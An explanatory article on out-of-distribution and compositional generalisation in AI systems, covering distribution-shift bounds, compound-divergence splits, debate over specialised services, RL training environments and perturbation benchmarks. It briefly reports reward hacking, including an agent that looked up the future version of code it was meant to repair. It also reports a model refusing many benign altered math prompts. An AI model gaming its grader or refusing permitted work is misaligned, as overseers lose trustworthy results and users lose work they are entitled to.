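# Out-of-distribution generalisation in multi-step and compositional AI tasks

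## What it means for a task to lie outside the training data

Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct performance by a machine-learning system on inputs unlike the examples from which it learned. Engineers collect these examples instead of writing rules by hand, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. Generalisation is the broader term for correct performance on any input that was not in the training data, however similar it is to one that was. Tasks with many steps or many interacting parts often require out-of-distribution generalisation. If a task draws on ten kinds of step, there are a thousand possible sequences of three steps and ten billion of ten, and even a very large set of examples contains only a small fraction of the ten-step sequences.

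A system's training distribution is the range of inputs it learned from and how often each kind occurred. The test distribution is the range and frequency of the inputs it receives later, when people test or use it. An input is out of distribution when it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it, so being out of distribution is a matter of degree.

In the standard test, researchers set aside a random part of a dataset, train the system on the rest and score it on the part it has not seen, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution. A good score shows that the system did more than memorise its examples, but not what it learned, because any accidental pattern in the data appears in both parts. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) review the consequences for language systems in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. On GLUE, a popular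 set of language-understanding tests, scores rose from between 60 and 70 in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later, while other researchers kept finding that high-scoring models failed on slightly different material. One cause was how people had written the data. In some datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the second sentence often contained a negation when it contradicted the first, so a model could guess many answers from the second sentence alone.

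This problem can arise even without a misleading pattern. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained image, language and medical-record models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run. The resulting models scored about equally well on held-out data, so the researchers could not use those scores to choose among them. But the models performed differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour under particular conditions of real use.

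### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose developers trained a travel-booking assistant on typed English requests for flights and hotels, with at most three legs to a trip.

A request can lie outside the training data because its content is new. For example, a traveller might name an airport that opened last month, so an AI assistant has to carry out a familiar procedure on an unfamiliar item.

Sometimes every step is familiar and only the combination is new. For example, an assistant may have learned to convert a fare into another currency, and separately to check a fare against an employer's spending limit, but no training example required it to check a converted fare. Primitive skills are the operations that researchers treat as basic units in an experiment, such as adding two numbers or looking up a fact. A system solves a compositional task by combining several primitive skills, using the output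 of one as the input to another. Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of primitive skills that the system has already learned.

A trip with nine legs poses a different problem. Each leg may be entirely ordinary, but the assistant must keep more dates consistent and has more chances to slip. Success on tasks with more steps than any in training is length generalisation. (Horizon length, a related measure, is the number of steps a system can complete without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%.)

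Finally, the domain or the format may change. For example, the passenger assistant may receive an order to ship freight, or an ordinary request may arrive as a spreadsheet instead of a message. Researchers call it transfer when a system uses a skill learned in one domain to do better in another.

Other authors classify these differences in other ways. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish six types of generalisation, including generalisation across languages and across domains, and concede that "domain" has no precise definition. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses three categories: task, length and format. It helps to state what changed, since an assistant that copes with any airport name may still lose track of a nine-leg trip. Real requests also combine several kinds of change. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution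 Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical question that involves an unfamiliar group of patients, a recent guideline and a new task format. They call this a compositional shift, using "compositional" in a different sense from the one above.

### How far a training score carries over

Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution, each over inputs paired with their correct answers. The pairing matters because a request can stay the same, word for word, while a change in an airline's baggage rules alters the right booking. Take a fixed predictor whose loss, a number for how bad an output is, always lies between 0 and B. Write L(P) and L(Q) for its average loss under the two distributions. Then

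L(Q) ≤ L(P) + B × TV(P, Q).

Here TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of cases. It equals half the sum of |P(z) − Q(z)| over all cases z. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) gives this short proof in a more general setting. The difference L(Q) − L(P) is the sum over all cases of loss(z) × (Q(z) − P(z)). Both distributions add up to 1, so subtracting B/2 from every loss leaves the sum unchanged. Each shifted loss lies between −B/2 and B/2, so the sum cannot exceed B/2 times the sum of |Q(z) − P(z)|. This product equals B × TV(P, Q). Zhao and colleagues state the bound with 2B in place of B, but B is enough when the loss is never negative. They also add a term for the error in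 estimating the training loss from a finite sample. Strictly, that term requires that the predictor was not fitted to that sample.

As a small example, let the loss be 1 for a wrong booking and 0 for a right one, so that B = 1. Suppose that requests come in three types, and that requests of the same type are alike in training and in use.

| Type of request | Share in training | Share in use | Failure rate |
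|---|---|---|---|
| Single flight | 70% | 40% | 2% |
| Flight and hotel | 25% | 30% | 4% |
| Three-leg trip | 5% | 30% | 40% |

The assistant fails on 4.4% of requests under the training distribution and on 14% in use. The total variation distance is half of 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 0.30, so the upper bound on the failure rate in use is 34.4%. The actual rate is well below this, but no smaller constant would work in general, because an assistant that booked every flight correctly and failed at everything else would go from 30% failures to 60%, a rise of exactly 0.30.

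Now suppose that every trip in use has at least four legs, while no trip in training had more than three. The distributions do not overlap, so the distance between them is 1 and the bound becomes L(Q) ≤ L(P) + B. This is uninformative because the loss can never exceed B anyway. The bound is the same whether the trips have four legs or forty, although most people would expect a lower loss on the four-leg trips.

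*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) traces bounds of this type to 2007 work by Ben-David and colleagues and identifies two defects. First, nobody can estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples. For example, two batches of long travel requests will share almost no text word for word, even when both come from the same source. Second, the distance ignores which predictors are under consideration, so it includes differences that affect none of their predictions. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that the distance also tends to be very large.

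Theorists responded with a narrower measure, the HΔH-divergence, which counts only differences that appear as disagreements between two predictors from the class available to the learner. For suitably limited classes, researchers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, in effect by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The resulting bound also includes the combined error on both distributions of the single predictor that does best on the two together. Calculating that error requires correct answers from the test distribution, which are often unavailable. If no predictor in the class does well on both distributions, the bound stays large even when the inputs look alike.

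If the training and test distributions do not overlap, a model can therefore succeed only by learning structure that they share. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) analyses one such case, in which a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German but has seen no examples of English into German. It can still answer an English-to-German query by writing the French first, because each step lies inside the training distribution even though the whole task does not. Intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought.

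Under their assumptions, the expected loss on the final answer is at most the sum of the expected losses on the steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much text each step produces but not on the number of steps. The sum can still grow with more steps. If the steps also differ from their training versions, the bound gains a term for each one that depends on the distance between its training and test distributions. The result is only useful for a model that performs each step accurately wherever it occurs and keeps a record of what the next step needs. Training on the steps does not guarantee such a model, and the models that Zhao and colleagues trained on artificial letter puzzles mostly failed on new combinations of steps.

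### Why the boundary is hard to draw for large models

All of this assumes that somebody knows the training distribution. Outsiders usually do not know it for a large language model, which learned to predict text from much of the internet. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, gives an average of 40 points out of 100. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the two are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies. Training data are among the subjects on which companies are least open, and the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports generally poor scores on data in all three years of the index.

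This secrecy makes experiments harder to interpret. Hupkes and colleagues point out that a researcher who tests a model on supposedly novel words can hardly show that those words were absent from its training data. An apparent success on an unfamiliar problem may reflect contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data.

Training also proceeds in stages, each with its own distribution. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a huge general collection. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further to imitate example solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Wang and colleagues define "out of distribution" separately for each stage. A programming request in an odd format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but none of the fine-tuning examples. If the model failed on it, the problem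 would be in following the instruction, and adding more facts about programming would be the wrong remedy. A broad training mixture, however, can make many target domains "less exotic", in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), because the model may have met similar language, code or patterns of reasoning before.

Full access to the training data would not settle whether a task lies outside it, because similarity depends on how a system represents its inputs. The clearest evidence comes from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built over 700 tests in which a model had to predict properties of materials from a group withheld from training, such as all compounds containing one chemical element. Most of these tests were easy. In one large database, the best model scored above 0.95,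 where 1 is perfect, for 85% of the withheld elements.

The results depended on how each model encoded the elements. Several models represented an element by attributes such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which placed an unseen element close to known ones. A language model that treated each element as a separate text symbol did worst on most of these tests, despite good results on ordinary held-out data. Li and colleagues suggest that its encoding may have carried too little information about which elements are similar.

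They therefore separate two senses of the term. Test data are statistically out of distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data, and representationally out of distribution if they fall outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation. For a model trained only on simpler materials, those with five or more elements met the statistical definition, yet 92% of them lay inside the training region. When oxygen was withheld, 87% of the oxygen compounds in another database lay outside it, and the score for those was close to 0. More training data of the same kind did not necessarily help in such cases. In the largest database, the error on withheld hydrogen compounds rose fivefold as the training set grew from ten thousand to a million materials.

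Novelty was a matter of degree even by this finer measure. Errors tended to fall as the density of nearby training examples rose, but only loosely, and Li and colleagues had to choose a cut-off between cases inside the training distribution and cases outside it. The percentages do not carry over to text, because these were models of crystals, most of them far smaller and narrower than a general language model. The dependence on representation does carry over, so the same request can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another trained on identical data.

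An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, using tools and seeing the results. Its own actions can take it outside the training data. If the travel assistant reserves the wrong hotel at step two, every later step starts from a situation created by that mistake, and clean training examples may contain nothing like it. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that the data a deployed language model meets depend partly on the model's own behaviour. Nobody can therefore fully specify the test distribution before the system runs.

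An agent's abilities also depend on its harness, the software around the model that supplies its context, memory and tools. A harness may support decomposition, in which the system divides a task into subtasks, solves them separately and combines the results. It may also provide facts the model lacks. Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply a fact missing from both its training and the data at hand, but a search tool can. For example, an assistant asked about flights from an airport that opened last month needs only the familiar skill of reading timetables if it has a live one, but has to guess if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues use "agentic" more strictly than usual, only for systems that also diagnose what is unfamiliar about an input, choose a suitable response and check the result.

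## Why useful work keeps bringing unfamiliar inputs

If developers could train a system on every kind of task it would later receive, it would rarely need to generalise out of distribution. AI researchers disagree about how close developers can come to this. Richard Ngo described two approaches in a 2020 report, *AGI Safety from First Principles*. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task they want it to perform. In the generalisation-based approach, they train it on other tasks, typically ones with plenty of data, and rely on it to learn new tasks with little or no task-specific training.

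Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, a general technology for which engineers still had to design every appliance. The systems that had recently mastered Go and StarCraft were task-based, since each had practised a single game extensively. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, was already an example of the generalisation-based approach, since after pretraining it could attempt many language tasks without separate training for each. People are another example, since they can learn accountancy even though neither evolution nor childhood gives them much practice at it.

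Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, commented on a draft of Ngo's that such a system might still have to read about a new task online and practise it. In a reply published in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, Ngo estimated that the practice would take a few subjective weeks or months, compared with many subjective centuries for StarCraft. Subjective time measures the system's own experience, so a computer that plays thousands of games at once can accumulate centuries of it quickly.

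### The chief-executive example

Ngo expected the task-based approach to struggle with jobs such as running a company. A chief executive sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and gives speeches. The right decision depends on a very wide context, including the company's industry, size and culture, its relations with competitors and governments, and how all of these will change over decades. Two companies deciding whether to open a second factory can need opposite answers, so a useful training example would have to include the context as well as the question.

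Such examples are scarce. Reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks, and there have been few chief executives by comparison. Their decisions are also hard to learn from, because the results can take years to appear and nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to.

Developers of game-playing systems make up for a shortage of training data by simulating games. A computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly and play as many games as are needed for training. Training a system to do a chief executive's job this way would require simulating customers, rivals, regulators and staff, all reacting to the company's decisions. Ngo thought it virtually impossible to produce large amounts of training data like this.

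Ngo did not rule out direct training for such jobs, given a huge research effort with help from other AI systems, but expected the generalisation-based approach to succeed well before that. For example, developers might train an agent to follow instructions in a simulated world quite unlike the real one, and it might pick up planning and learning skills that are also useful in a company. People become competent executives without making millions of practice decisions, so this sort of reuse is possible. But the human case doesn't show which training tasks would give a machine the same skills, so the argument is stronger on the limits of direct training than on what should replace it.

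Ngo also conceded that the two approaches form a spectrum, because it is partly arbitrary where one task ends and another begins. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, trained only against itself and then faced opponents with very different styles of play. One could describe this as a single task, or as two tasks with generalisation from one to the other. Either way, playing itself and playing those opponents are closely related, whereas Ngo expected many economically important jobs to require generalisation from very different tasks. Developers can also combine the approaches. In the published comments, the researcher Paul Christiano hoped that developers would train models in simulation and then continue on samples of real situations, and he thought that having to rely on generalisation alone would be a bad position.

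### Counting the combinations

Running a company is an extreme case, but the number of possible combinations is a problem in ordinary office work too. Suppose an assistant has twenty skills, such as finding a record, converting a currency or drafting a message, and a job uses five of them in order. If skills can repeat, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. Forbidding repeats still leaves about 1.9 million. If each step could also apply to any of ten kinds of record, the 3.2 million sequences would each have 100,000 versions, making 320 billion in total.

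Now suppose that developers collect a million examples at random and that all 3.2 million sequences are equally common. Each sequence has a 73% chance of being absent from the training data, so about 73% of later requests will use a sequence the assistant wasn't trained on.

Real work is spread less evenly, and many of the possible sequences would be pointless. Suppose that half of all requests follow one of a hundred common routines, while the other half are spread evenly over the remaining sequences. The million examples will cover the common routines thoroughly, but only about half a million will come from the remaining sequences, and 86% of those sequences will not appear at all. About 43% of later requests will therefore use a sequence that is not in the examples.

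The assistant need not fail on sequences it has not seen. If it has learned each skill in a form that works anywhere, it may need to see very few sequences, as when a model translated from English to German by way of French. But there are too many sequences for developers to list them all, so the assistant must generalise to some extent.

Requests also vary in wording. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports results on Calendar Gym, a set of scheduling tasks built by the company Turing. Agents succeeded on roughly 90% of tasks that named calendars by explicit identifiers, but on only about 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in natural language. The drop may come from the added step of working out which calendar a description refers to, rather than from unfamiliar wording itself. Either way, a good score on neatly specified tasks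 is weak evidence that an agent can handle requests as people actually phrase them.

### Rare cases and a changing world

Longer jobs are more likely to include a situation that is missing from the training data. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of presenting one, a job of 300 steps has a 26% chance of including at least one. Some tests of AI agents already use jobs of this length. Halluminate, a company that builds such tests and training material for agents, describes one on its website, *RL Environments for Financial Services*, in which agents carry out the checks that precede a company acquisition. The test has 88 problems, and attempts can run to hundreds of steps.

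More training data covers more rare cases, but it cannot include things that did not exist when developers collected it. Tax rates change, software companies rearrange their menus, and a supplier that was reliable in the spring may be bankrupt by the autumn. A model's parameters stay fixed until somebody trains it again. Until then, the model may lack new information and also make mistakes by applying rules that used to be right. A search tool can provide current information, but the agent still has to recognise that it needs to search.

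### The case for many specialised services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) presents the strongest opposing view. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a limited task such as translation or aircraft design. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection can take on any task without any single system having to be good at everything.

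Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks are near one another. Each service is a tile covering part of that space, and broader services are larger tiles. The system represents tasks and services as long lists of numbers, chosen so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. To find a service for a request, it looks for the nearest one. If the match is only approximate, that service may still be a good starting point for further training.

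Some tasks will fall into gaps between the tiles. For these, Drexler proposes a "backstop" of systems that have learned how to train other systems and can produce a new service on demand. A broader layer, which needs more resources, supports this backstop with AI systems that do research and search for new designs, training methods and data. An unfamiliar task therefore takes more time and resources at first, then becomes routine.

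This arrangement handles rare cases well. Drexler points out that a central developer of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving every day. If an event happens once in ten million miles, someone who drives ten thousand miles a year would meet it about once in a thousand years, but a fleet that covers five million miles a day would record it every other day. Developers can then train every car on the recordings. They can handle changes in the world the same way, with a delay between the first encounter and the next update.

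The method works best when many copies do similar work and the results come quickly, which is true of driving but much less true of running a company. Training a new service also requires data, which Ngo argued are lacking for the work of chief executives. Ngo had separately objected in 2019 that many complex tasks do not divide neatly into services.

The researcher Adam Gleave developed Drexler's idea into an objection to Ngo's draft. He argued that narrow AI systems that are very good at training other systems and at building simulations of valuable tasks might together quickly produce superhuman systems for most of the economy, even if no single agent could generalise. Gleave therefore cares about whether the whole arrangement can succeed at new tasks with few resources.

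Ngo replied that this could happen in two ways. The new systems might learn quickly because they inherit knowledge from the system that trains them, for example by copying its parameters. Ngo would count that as the generalisation-based approach, since one system's earlier learning helps another with a new task. Or the new systems might start with no knowledge and learn quickly because the system that trains them is skilled at building simulations and choosing training settings. Ngo found this second possibility coherent but unlikely to produce a replacement for a chief executive, for the reasons already given.

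Gleave answered by comparing how much human time and computing each approach needs. Copying parameters takes almost no human time and little computing. Having AI systems train a new system from scratch also takes almost no human time, but a lot of computing. Training led by people takes a lot of both. If computing became abundant enough, it might hardly matter to a customer whether a new service had inherited its knowledge or learned everything from scratch. That seems right where a good simulation exists, but without one, extra computing only gives the system more practice in the wrong conditions.

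### What developers went on to build

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, according to *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a 2023 review of the original report. Instead, general pretraining produced a single technology, the large language model, that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler writes that this significantly, though not decisively, weakens the earlier argument that a single system with such broad abilities would be too complex.

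Drexler still thinks the services model describes the industry well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs with further training and instructions. This makes the models cheaper and more reliable. But these services inherit most of their knowledge from the same pretrained model, which makes them generalisation-based by Ngo's test. In 2019, Drexler had in mind a collection of separately built systems, not many copies of one model doing different jobs.

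Even after pretraining, models still needed training for particular kinds of work. In 2025 and 2026, developers paid for large numbers of reinforcement learning environments, which are controlled settings where an agent can practise. Each task in an environment has an instruction and a grader, usually a program or another AI model, that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build these environments.

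Mathematics and programming environments came first and are still the most common. Newer environments include copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, which supplies financial data. In the Airbnb copy, an agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. A copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a programming environment often contains only one. The people Barber and Denain consulted expected strong growth in office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. They also saw growing interest in longer tasks that involve several applications.

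Some companies now specialise in building these training environments. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* explains that AI developers outsource much of the copying of websites because it is slow, routine engineering. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that one supplier, Fleet, was valued at $750 million. Another, Halluminate, focuses on investment banking, private equity and consulting. Investors were still funding the field in the second half of 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* and Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. The amounts raised are evidence of demand, but they don't measure how much of the world's work the environments cover. Barber and Denain describe the market as largely closed to outsiders.

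Prices are better known. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's sources mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging application Slack. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, developers could try to buy one task for every sequence of the twenty skills described above.

| Steps in the job | Possible sequences | Cost at $200 a task | Cost at $2,000 a task |
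|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160,000 | $32 million | $320 million |
| 5 | 3.2 million | $640 million | $6.4 billion |
| 6 | 64 million | $12.8 billion | $128 billion |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | $256 billion | $2.56 trillion |

For comparison, the AI developer Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. That would pay for somewhere between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, if none of it went on the environments themselves. A rich company could therefore conceivably buy one task for every five-step sequence, with no variation in content, but it could not come close to covering every six-step sequence. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task for computing during training, which would add $7.7 billion for the 3.2 million five-step sequences.

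These calculations would change if AI systems could build good environments by themselves, as Gleave imagined, but in early 2026 they could not. The most common worry among Barber and Denain's sources was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, one programming agent looked up the future version of the code it was supposed to repair. Builders needed many rounds of checking to close such loopholes. A researcher at one AI developer complained that people were using AI to produce buggy copies of websites, which made many environments useless. Quality control was the bottleneck, and it still took a lot of human time.

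Developers do not seem to be trying to buy every sequence. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills, which makes sense if the aim is to teach skills that the model will reuse elsewhere. One founder, however, thought that mathematics tasks transferred less well than others. The training also depends on generalisation to get started, because the model's first successes at a task have to come from what it learned before. This kind of reinforcement learning works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so a model that fails every attempt at a task learns nothing from it. Several people therefore wanted tasks on which the model already succeeded 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

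This combination falls between the two ends of Ngo's spectrum. Pretraining gives a model a small chance of success at many kinds of work, and training in environments then makes some of them familiar. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has invested in an environment company, doubts the second step. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) quotes him as "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically". Environments can also be used to test models and produce example solutions for supervised fine-tuning, so they could remain valuable even if developers changed how they train models in them.

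None of the environments that Barber and Denain describe resembles the chief executive's job. One founder said that AI developers look for work that is valuable and quantifiable, and a program can check an expense report within seconds. Plato's simulated jobs may come closer to Ngo's example, since an artificial office could include colleagues, files and conflicting requests. But to grade a company's strategy, the simulation would also have to predict how customers and competitors would respond over several years.

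## How generalisation is measured

Developers who buy training environments hope that a model will apply what it learns there to other tasks. Checking this requires test questions that differ from the training data in a known way. Researchers who train a model themselves can choose exactly what to leave out of the training data. When a company has trained the model on undisclosed data, outsiders have to find questions that are unlikely to be in that data, then work out whether a low score is due to the questions being new or to something else.

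### Holding out combinations

In a controlled split, researchers keep some combinations of primitive skills out of the training data while making sure every skill still appears there. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with questions about films. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Both sets use the same names, verbs and question patterns equally often, so an unknown word cannot explain a failure.

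Early tests of this kind were hard to compare because researchers meant different things by "compositional". *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) separated five meanings and designed a test for each. The models tested learned an artificial language of editing instructions, in which "reverse A B C" means C B A. Instructions can contain other instructions, to any depth.

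The systematicity test measures compositional generalisation by testing the model on instructions that contain two words that each appear in training, but never together. The productivity test measures length generalisation.

Substitutivity means that swapping a word for a synonym leaves the result unchanged. To test it, researchers add a second word for an existing instruction. In one version, both words occur equally often and in similar contexts. In another, one of the words appears only in very short instructions, so the model's only evidence that the two are equivalent is their effect on the output.

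Localism concerns whether a model works out each part of an instruction before combining the parts. In 14 − (2 + 3), for example, replacing (2 + 3) with 5 should not change the answer. The test compares a model's output for a whole instruction with its output when it is forced to process the parts separately first. If the two outputs differ, the model is using some other method to process the whole instruction, even if one of the outputs is correct.

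In the overgeneralisation test, researchers put examples that break a general rule into the training data and watch whether the model applies the rule to them anyway. If it does, the wrong answer is evidence that the model has learned the rule, just as a child who says "goed" instead of "went" has evidently learned the rule for the past tense.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, and passing all five isn't always desirable. The meaning of an English phrase often depends on the rest of the sentence, so a model that interpreted each phrase in isolation would misread it. Hupkes and colleagues chose an artificial language because results from ordinary text are ambiguous. A model may fail on ordinary text because its training data didn't require it to combine parts, or succeed by relying on memorised patterns. The drawback is that their results describe only models trained on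 an artificial language.

Results also depend on the random seed. Hupkes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models had to apply lookup tables one after another, and very few of the many seeds produced a model that learned to combine them.

### Compound divergence

Holding out combinations by hand doesn't show how different the test is from the training data. Keysers and colleagues quantify this difference. They call the basic elements atoms and the combinations compounds. In a good split, the training and test sets have nearly the same distribution of atoms, but their distributions of compounds are as different as possible.

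Suppose that compound k accounts for a share p(k) of all compounds in the training set and a share q(k) in the test set. Then

compound divergence = 1 − Σ p(k)^0.1 × q(k)^0.9,

where the sum runs over all compounds. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no compound appears in both. Atom divergence uses the same formula with 0.5 for both exponents. The small exponent on p(k) reflects a judgement that what matters most is whether a compound occurs in training at all, and that its exact frequency matters less.

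For example, two question patterns, "Who…" and "Did X…", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce", give four compounds. The table lists their shares in the order Who–direct, Who–produce, Did–direct, Did–produce. In every case, each pattern makes up half of the patterns and each verb makes up half of the verbs, so the atom divergence is always 0.

| Split | Training shares (%) | Test shares (%) | Total variation distance | Compound divergence |
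|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common test compounds are rare in training | 45, 5, 5, 45 | 5, 45, 45, 5 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Half of the test is new | 50, 0, 0, 50 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| All of the test is new | 50, 0, 0, 50 | 0, 50, 50, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When half of the test set is new, only two compounds occur in both sets. Each contributes 0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9, or about 0.27, so the divergence is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. The total variation distance ranks the first two splits in the opposite order, because it treats a change in frequency the same whether or not the compound appeared in training.

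The full method also counts larger compounds, and gives less weight to those that nearly always occur inside an even larger one. To build a split, a program starts with two empty sets and adds one example at a time, choosing whichever keeps both divergences closest to their targets. On real datasets, this procedure reached a compound divergence of about 0.7 while keeping the atom divergence at about 0.02.

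Keysers and colleagues applied this to 239,357 questions, mostly about films, generated from 443 rules. The task was to translate each question into a database query. They trained three kinds of neural network, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. After training on about 96,000 examples, all three scored between 97% and 99% on a random split, but only between 15% and 19% on the splits with maximum divergence. Their most common mistake was to leave out part of the question.

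Test questions in those splits were also somewhat longer than training questions, so length might have caused the differences in accuracy. Across many splits, however, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) found the same relationship in networks designed specifically to generalise to new combinations.

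All of these networks were trained from scratch, so their scores are out of date. The method is still useful, and *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends it to data not generated by rules. The paper treats symbols in the target output, such as "longest" and "river", as atoms, and combinations of them, such as "longest(river)", as compounds. A program then swaps examples between the training and test sets as long as this increases the divergence, while ensuring that every atom appears at least once in the training set.

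Even a perfect split controls only the data that researchers supply, and a pretrained model may have already seen the tested combinations of skills during pretraining. A high score therefore would not show that the model had combined the skills for the first time, though a low score would still show a weakness.

### Altering known problems

To test an existing model, researchers can take a well-known problem and change details that should not matter. The most widely used source is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. GSM-Symbolic turns 100 of these problems into templates (*LPDS*, 2026). Each template fixes the solution steps but leaves the names, objects and numbers open, so a computer can generate as many versions as needed.

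*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites two early studies, both from 2024, in which reordering the statements of a problem cut accuracy by over 30% and adding a single clause cut it by up to 65%. Many people read such results as evidence that language models reproduce memorised solutions.

Changing only the names and numbers has a less certain effect. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the GSM-Symbolic comparison with proper significance tests. For five models, the difference between original and altered problems disappeared under every version of the prompt. Bigger numbers may also explain a drop, since they make the arithmetic harder. The reanalysis covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it corrects the earlier claims but provides little evidence about current systems.

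Average scores can also hide how many individual answers changed. Suppose that, on a test of a hundred problems, one model fails two that it solved before the change, while another fails twelve that it solved before and solves ten that it failed before. Both scores drop by two points, but the second model is far less stable. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) therefore classifies each problem by whether the answer went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right or stayed the same.

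Newer models are much less affected by superficial changes to a problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. Changes in format and wording mostly had little effect on the stronger models, but these models still did badly when a change made a problem impossible to answer and the right response was to decline.

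*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can still solve problems when the text is harder to read. It takes problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and applies 13 reversible changes, such as spelling every word backwards or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt always explains how to undo the change, and the mathematics stays the same. Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average and all of it on some changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mostly kept their accuracy.

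Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the altered prompts, which lowered its score without showing whether it could have solved the problems. Golikov and colleagues also counted answers as wrong if they exceeded a length limit, so part of the open-weight models' drop in score may come from the extra text they needed for decoding.

Irrelevant information seems to be a more persistent problem. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam without changing what was asked or the correct answer. Accuracy fell by about twelve percentage points, both for models that reason at length before answering and for those that don't. If anything, the models rated the altered questions as easier than the originals.

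A drop in performance on altered problems shows that a model depends on details that should not matter. Stable performance is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the altered problems still closely resemble ones the model may have learned to solve.

### Changing the rules and writing new questions

Researchers can move further from the training data with counterfactual tests, in which the answer has to follow from a rule that differs from the one common in that data. In base ten, 27 + 35 is 62, but in base eight, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, it is 64. A model that answers 62 to the base-eight problem has probably added in base ten.

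A model may fail under an unusual rule because the rule is harder or because the model misunderstood it. If the rule is to use base eight, for example, a sensible control is to ask the model to count in base eight first. Similarly, in one of their changes, Golikov and colleagues replaced words with their opposites and stated the new meanings in the prompt, so that "most", for example, stood for "least". This tests whether a model can set aside the usual meaning of a word while it solves a problem.

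Problem generators can produce an unlimited number of new questions. *SPARK* (2026) describes a set of 4,500 generated problems, split equally among symbol manipulation, logical inference and questions about networks of connected points. A conventional program computes every correct answer. Each problem has a difficulty rating based on factors the generator controls, such as the number of steps and the amount of irrelevant information. However, new questions can still be the same kind as those in a model's training data, and a developer who has the generator can train a model on as many of its questions as it likes.

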